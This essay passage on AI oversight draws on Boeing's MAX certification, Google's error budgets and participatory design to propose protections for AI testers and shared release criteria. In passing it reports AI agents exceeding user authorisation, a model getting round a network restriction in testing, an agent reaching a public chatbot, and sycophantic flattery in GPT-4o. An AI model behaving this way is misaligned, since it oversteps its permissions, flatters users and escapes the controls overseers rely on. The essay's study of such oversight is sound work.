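The MAX had to meet a numerical safety limit, but which limit applied depended on engineers' assumptions. Under aviation rules, the worse a failure's effects would be, the rarer it must be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once per billion flight hours, while one with only "major" effects may happen about once per 100,000 flight hours. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and respond within about four seconds, and it rated the fault in normal flight as major. If it had assumed that some pilots would not respond in time, the fault would have fallen into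 a much stricter category, and relying on one sensor would have been very hard to justify.

In its September 2020 report on the aircraft, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. Another of these employees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

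The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees reported feeling undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure kept those who knew about the simulator test silent, since some may have thought the problem was solved or assumed that someone else would pass it on. But a regulator that relies on company staff to report problems needs almost all of them to feel safe doing so.

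### The reform law and what the panel found

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, tries to make the checkers less dependent on their employer. The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses for the work, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. A supervisor who harasses or threatens a checker to influence a finding breaks the law. The Act also extends aviation's whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees. To prevent the kind of mistake that made MCAS look acceptable, it bars the FAA from delegating certain checks on critical systems until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

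The Act also created an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its checkers, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some opportunities remained in setting pay and ranking staff for layoffs. The panel also found that senior managers' view of the company's safety culture did not match other employees' experience of it, and that some staff were unsure how to report a concern or whether anyone would follow it up.

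A manager can exert this kind of pressure without threatening anyone. Suppose a checker delays a project by a month, and the project's manager later helps rank engineers for a pay rise. The checker may never find out why she came in the bottom half, and a law against threats would do little to help her. Keeping project managers out of decisions about her pay would protect her much better.

### What delegation would need in AI

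Engineers who test models at an AI company are in a similar position to Boeing's checkers, but they have no regulator to report to. A company could still adopt some of the protections. It could give the head of the product team no say over testers' pay, let testers talk to an outside evaluator without asking first, and treat pressure to change a result as misconduct. Boeing's checkers get advice directly from the FAA's specialists, whereas OpenAI chooses which employees its outside assessor, Apollo Research, may interview.

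The regulator's power to withhold approval would not transfer to AI, because no US agency has to certify an AI model before its release. The European Commission's AI Office does not approve each model in advance either. A Boeing engineer who refuses to make a finding withholds something the aircraft legally needs, while an AI tester who refuses to sign a report has only the power that company policy gives her.

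Aviation also bases its severity categories on decades of accident investigations, while AI companies are still arguing about what should count as a severe failure. A future AI regulator would probably have to delegate, because it would struggle to hire enough specialists and the companies would know their own models best. The MAX case suggests that the regulator should have its own staff examine the newest and most dangerous capabilities until it understands the assumptions behind the companies' tests. If it delegated everything from the start, it might save time, but it would have nobody who could tell whether a finding was wrong.

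### Google's error budgets

Google began building its site reliability engineering teams in 2003. These teams keep services such as search and email running. They have a long-standing conflict with the developers who write new features, because developers want to release changes quickly and changes cause many of the failures that reliability engineers have to fix. If the two groups argue about each release separately, the result may depend on who is more stubborn or has more senior allies.

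*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, describes a way to settle most of these arguments beforehand. The product's managers set a reliability target for the service. The target is below 100% because perfection would be extremely expensive and users would hardly notice the difference, since their own internet connections fail more often. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure the service is allowed in a given period.

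For a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days, the budget is

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes.

As long as a service has some of its error budget left, developers can release new features. Once the service has used it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. They can still release urgent repairs and security fixes.

Suppose that a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes on day 3, and another takes it down for 20 minutes on day 12. The total of 45 minutes exceeds the budget, so releases stop. If Google counts downtime over the previous 30 days, the first outage no longer counts on day 33, and releases can resume after about three weeks. The developers could have avoided this by testing the second release more carefully, and they had a strong reason to after losing more than half their budget on day 3.

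Monitoring software measures the outages, so neither side controls the figures. The reliability engineer does not have to prove that the next release will fail or quantify her unease about it. The freeze is also less personal because the developers' own managers agreed to the rule before anyone knew whom it would affect.

People can still override the error budget. A sample policy that Google published in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) refers disagreements about the budget to the chief technology officer. But to let a release through, an executive has to make an exception to a known rule, which is more conspicuous than siding with one team in an ordinary meeting.

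### Harms that fit a budget

Error budgets would suit AI failures that are fairly common, easy to detect and limited in the harm each does, such as an agent exceeding what the user has authorised, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A company could allow this in at most one task in 10,000. If customers ran five million tasks a month, the budget would be 500 incidents. After that, the company would release no new abilities for the agent until the rate fell. A rule like this would also have helped Shane Jones when he complained to Microsoft about Copilot Designer's images.

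Someone would first have to decide what counts as an incident. An outage is easy to define because a request either gets a proper reply in time or doesn't. People may disagree about whether an answer was flattering, or whether an agent reasonably guessed that it had permission. If the product team grades the unclear cases, it can stay within budget by grading them generously. The graders would therefore need to work for someone other than the product team, and the company would have to check their work against a sample graded by outsiders.

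Some failures also go undetected. An outage sets off an alarm, but a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon looks like a service that is working well. An error budget based on logged incidents would have counted none on Anthropic's contractor platforms during the months when logging was off.

Catastrophic harms do not fit a budget at all. No sensible company would permit a certain number of them each month, and waiting for the first would defeat the purpose. Testing beforehand is hard too, because it takes a great many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a company would need

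n ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3 million

trials without a single failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials, and an attacker would look for others.

A company could instead set a budget for the smaller failures that might come before a disaster, such as a model getting round a network restriction during a test. With such a budget, OpenAI would have decided, before its agent reached a public chatbot in September 2026, how many breaches of each kind should stop the work. The limit for the most serious kind might well be one. An engineer could then have pointed to the count without waiting for executives to become alarmed.

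This would give staff a reason to hide breaches, since each report would bring a freeze closer. Google's automatic monitoring avoids much of this problem for outages, and an AI company would need something similar. The company would also need to stop its leaders from loosening the limit when a competitor releases something impressive, as a Google director suggested doing with fairness scores after ChatGPT's launch. If changing a limit required the board's consent and a public notice, engineers and the public would at least know that it had changed.

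## Participatory design: engineers and workers as authors of the rules

NASA's dissent process and Google's error budgets are only as good as their rules, so it matters who writes those rules. Participatory design is a family of methods that let people who use a technology, or live with its effects, help design it and set the terms on which others introduce it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say over the computers arriving in factories. Researchers now use similar methods to write AI checklists and tests with the people who will apply them, though these people usually lack the legal rights that Scandinavian workers had.

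### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with the Norwegian Computing Center on the systems that employers used to plan and monitor production. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-invented object-oriented programming, led the research. The researchers first planned a conventional study of the systems, ending in a report to the union. They dropped this plan because a report would not have helped the members argue with their managers. Instead, workers at several factories investigated their own employers' systems, with the researchers as teachers, and decided what to demand. The project's success was measured by what the union and its branches then did.

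In 1975 Norway's national union and employers' federations signed an agreement on computer systems. Employers had to tell workers' representatives about a planned system early enough for them to respond, and in language a non-specialist could follow. Workers could elect a data steward, a representative for computer matters, with access to documents and a right to training. Norway wrote similar rights into its Working Environment Act of 1977. A Swedish law that took effect the same year required employers to negotiate with the union before making important changes.

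These rights went further than consultation because management could no longer choose whether to ask workers, which workers to ask or how much to tell them. Colleagues, rather than a manager, chose the data steward. The rights did not include a general veto. A Swedish employer could usually go ahead if negotiations failed, but it first had to defend its plan to people who had read the documents.

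Unions found that they could object to a supplier's system but rarely had a better one to propose. From 1981 to 1985, the UTOPIA project tried to change that. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers struggled to comment on technical diagrams, so the team built mock-ups from cardboard and plywood. By acting out a day's work with these, the typographers could show what was wrong with a design instead of describing it. Most newspapers bought other systems, and the mock-ups had more lasting influence than the product.

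The Scandinavian unions represented much of the workforce and had legal backing, whereas American AI engineers have almost no unions. The typographers were also protecting their own skills and jobs, while an AI safety rule mostly protects other people. Engineers who own shares in the company may lose money by making the rule strict. Although engineers can contribute knowledge to such a rule, they cannot speak for everyone it affects.

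### Informed, consulted or sharing the decision

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) offers a way to distinguish these arrangements. Arnstein was writing about American city planning, in which officials invited poor residents to take part in programmes meant to help them. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or correct their attitudes. She classed the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. Residents gain real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

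Placation is the easiest rung to mistake for power because residents may sit on a committee and give advice, but officials keep "the continued right to decide". In a partnership, residents can negotiate and make trade-offs with officials.

An engineer who is allowed to read a summary of test results is on the informing rung. Anthropic consults its staff by surveying them about a model's abilities or asking them to comment on a draft report. Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, requires the testing team to tell senior leaders when a model exceeds a critical threshold. Those leaders then approve the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision". The review scored Amazon 10% on whether it has people who can advise and challenge management, because the policy specifies who reviews the evidence but doesn't clearly give anyone the role of challenger.

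The ladder was designed for conflicts between residents and officials, and it fits a company imperfectly. A higher rung is not always better, since a testing team with full control over releases would also control the standard by which others judge its work. The Scandinavian agreements are also hard to place on the ladder because workers could negotiate, as in a partnership, but the employer usually made the final decision.

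### What testers of generative AI report

Recent studies suggest that many people who test generative AI have little say in decisions about it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed seventeen people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, a flaw the defenders could not fix. The leaders were furious and told the team to stop attacking.

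Other testers had little say over what to look for. One checked a social media company's comment-writing bot against a list of banned keywords, and his team discussed only the words it had been assigned. Such a team can work carefully and still miss every harm that the list's writers did not think of.

The testers often had low status as well. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These accounts come from a small sample recruited partly through personal contacts, so they can't establish how common such treatment is. Still, they show why attending a meeting may give a tester little influence if the tester's boss has already indicated which result he wants.

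Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed nineteen people who evaluate products built on language models, mostly models from other companies. Teams often collected results they could not act on, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the system that retrieves documents or the model itself. The researchers defend informal "vibe checks" as a necessary response to unpredictable models and recommend making them more systematic.

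It also separates three choices that people often conflate: what quality matters, how to measure it and what result is good enough. A team might care about accuracy, measure it with an F1 score (which combines the share of the system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds) and require a score above 0.95. Setting that threshold is a judgement about how much failure is acceptable, even though it looks like a technical choice. Engineers who may choose only the measurement have no part in that judgement.

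*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible AI work less priority than other development, and more than 100 found the available guidance or tools too general for real projects. Nineteen proposed something tailored to a particular use or stage of development, often designed with practitioners. One of the reviewed studies, from Norway, linked practitioners' interest in users' views to the country's tradition of participatory design.

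The review found better awareness and more formal procedures than in earlier years. But 106 of the studies it reviewed used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. There is good evidence that practitioners like tools they helped to design, but very little evidence about whether those tools prevent harm.

### A checklist written with its users

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account of such a process in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worked with 48 practitioners from twelve technology companies, including product managers, data scientists, designers and software engineers. They first held fourteen interviews about how people dealt with unfair AI systems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and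 some colleagues drafted a checklist covering six stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch, with six to fourteen items for each.

They then held 27 ninety-minute workshops in two rounds. Participants marked items they wanted to reword, add or remove with sticky notes, and those their team would find especially easy or hard with coloured dots. The researchers revised the draft after each round. In the second round they also showed participants storyboards of the checklist succeeding or failing in a company, and asked them to draw their own ideal version.

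The participants mainly influenced how teams would use the list. They identified points where work already paused, so that a team could go through the items without adding a meeting. They wanted product managers to be able to adapt the list to each product. Some feared that fixed thresholds would be easy to game, and the final list has none. Teams using it are meant to "scrutinize" a plan and define their own fairness criteria.

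That choice makes sense for a checklist meant to start a discussion, but it would weaken a release rule. An engineer can point to a missed number, but a manager can always claim to have scrutinised something. Gaming is more a reason to protect the people who set and check the number, and to change the test when teams learn to beat it, than a reason to have no number.

Participants did not expect a checklist to work by itself. Fairness work depended largely on committed individuals who chose to raise it, one of whom called themselves "the annoying squeaky wheel". Another said that teams short of time first dropped whatever was not an official process. Participants wanted leaders to make fairness a priority and include it in the measures used to judge teams. They had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Teams once shipped products with known accessibility problems, but such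 problems now blocked a launch. Checklists also carry a risk seen in aviation, where pilots skipped or merged items that seemed redundant and missed critical actions.

By Arnstein's standard, the workshops were closer to consultation than to partnership. The researchers wrote the first draft and controlled the final version. They included items on seeking the views of affected groups at every stage, although most participants thought this would be difficult. This may have been right, since people should not always be able to remove a duty they find inconvenient. No company had promised to adopt the result. Microsoft later published an AI fairness checklist that refers readers to the study. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues went on to study how practitioners adapt such a list to their own work.

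### Knowing what is wrong and being able to change it

A checklist can help an engineer recognise a problem without giving her any power to fix it. David Gray Widder and three colleagues examined that gap in *It's about power* (2023), using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. They asked software engineers to describe their own ethical concerns, rather than choose from a list, and to say what they had done about them. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to military work, surveillance and whether a whole industry should exist.

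Money and immigration status affected what people felt able to do. An engineer with savings can refuse a task more easily than one who supports a family on each month's pay. A foreign engineer whose American work visa depends on her employer may have only sixty days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Seniority helps, but Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. In the checklist study, a colleague of the junior designers said it was easy for senior staff on a panel to urge everyone to act ethically and not worry about their careers.

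The survey cannot show how many engineers have such concerns, because people with something to report may have been more likely to answer. Whatever the number, a company that invites "an engineer" to help write a rule may get someone who cannot safely disagree. Contractors have even less security. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reports that short contracts, limited healthcare and possible non-disclosure agreements make it hard for red-teamers to discuss and improve their conditions.

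### When participation is a cover

A company can hold workshops about a decision it has already made, then describe the result as its employees' choice. In extracts from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* published by Connection Newspapers, Arnstein calls consultation on its own "still a sham" because nothing assures people that officials will take their ideas into account. An engineer who helped write a weak rule will also find it harder to criticize a release that the rule permits.

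Defenders of participation can answer that a flawed process may still reveal facts that executives lacked, such as a broken grader or a harm nobody had listed. It can also leave a record, so that if testers asked for a limit of 1% and executives chose 5%, the executives cannot later claim that nobody warned them. And a process that managers start can become more than a token. Arnstein's ladder leaves out cases she herself worked on, in which local governments took the lead in building long-term partnerships with community groups.

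The record is a good answer only if the participants can keep it and show it to others. Otherwise the company controls both the evidence and how it is described. A fair test of any such process is whether the participants could have changed the outcome on a point where the company stood to lose something, and whether they ever did. The number of workshops and the participants' satisfaction are not enough to establish this.

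### A release criterion that several people write

The following invented example shows how a company could share the writing of a release criterion. It concerns flattery, a fault that OpenAI's testers sensed in GPT-4o in April 2025 but had no test for.

The company forms a group of eight. Testers elect two of their colleagues, as Norwegian workers elected data stewards. The other members are a product engineer, an engineer who builds safeguards, a psychiatrist, a contractor who rates the model's answers, and two users chosen by an outside patients' organisation. The users matter because engineers' priorities differ from the public's. One survey in Deng and colleagues' review found that the public put more weight on safety and privacy. Everyone is paid for their time, and the contractor gets written permission to speak freely.

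The group may change what the test measures and how, who grades the answers, and what result is good enough. It may tighten the company's existing safety limits but not loosen them. To choose a pass mark, it could use a method from *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), in which staff at the lending charity Kiva discussed what would indicate the best, a middling and a failed level of fairness for a particular group of people.

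Suppose the group writes 500 conversations in which a user proposes something harmful, such as stopping prescribed medicine, and graders count how often the model encourages it. Some members propose allowing up to ten encouraging answers, and others up to five. The group would accept a model that encourages the user 1% of the time, but not one that does so 3% of the time. If the conversations are independent, chance affects the result as follows.

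| Most harmful answers allowed | Chance that the 3% model passes | Chance that the 1% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 11% | about 1% |
| 5 | less than 1% | about 38% |

The lower limit protects users better but would often delay a good model. Calculation can't settle which error to risk, because releasing a bad model harms users, while delaying a good one mostly harms the company. The group exists so that its members can make this choice together. The group could also pay for more conversations, which would make both errors less likely. If the members still disagree, the board's safety committee chooses between their written proposals and explains its choice.

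Before finalizing the rule, the group tries it on older models, much as the typographers tried their cardboard workstations. If the flattering version of GPT-4o passed a test, that test would need more work. The group then finalizes the rule before anyone tests the new model, and withholds the test conversations from the engineers who train it. If a grader later turns out to be faulty, testers may repair it, but they must record the change and rerun the test on the older models.

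The people who run the test should not also decide how much a failure matters. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar division among practitioners working at or with one online shopping platform, where one person's work includes safety tests before release and another rates the severity of reported failures.

Only the chief executive may ask for a waiver, and the board's safety committee must agree. The waiver names both, gives the test result and the reason for going ahead, and expires after thirty days. The group sees it before the release and can attach a reply. The company publishes the waiver and any reply in the system card, removing only details that would help someone misuse the model. The chief executive and the committee can therefore still release a model that fails, but they can't hide the decision or present it as the group's.

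On Arnstein's ladder, this would be a partnership over the rule but not over exceptions to it. Its main weakness is that the company created the group and could abolish it, whereas a Norwegian employer could not abolish the data steward. For catastrophic risks, a large developer could write the group's role into its published safety framework, and California law would then require the developer to follow that framework until it published a change. For flattery, the group would probably have to rely on an employment contract, a union agreement or a promise from the company.
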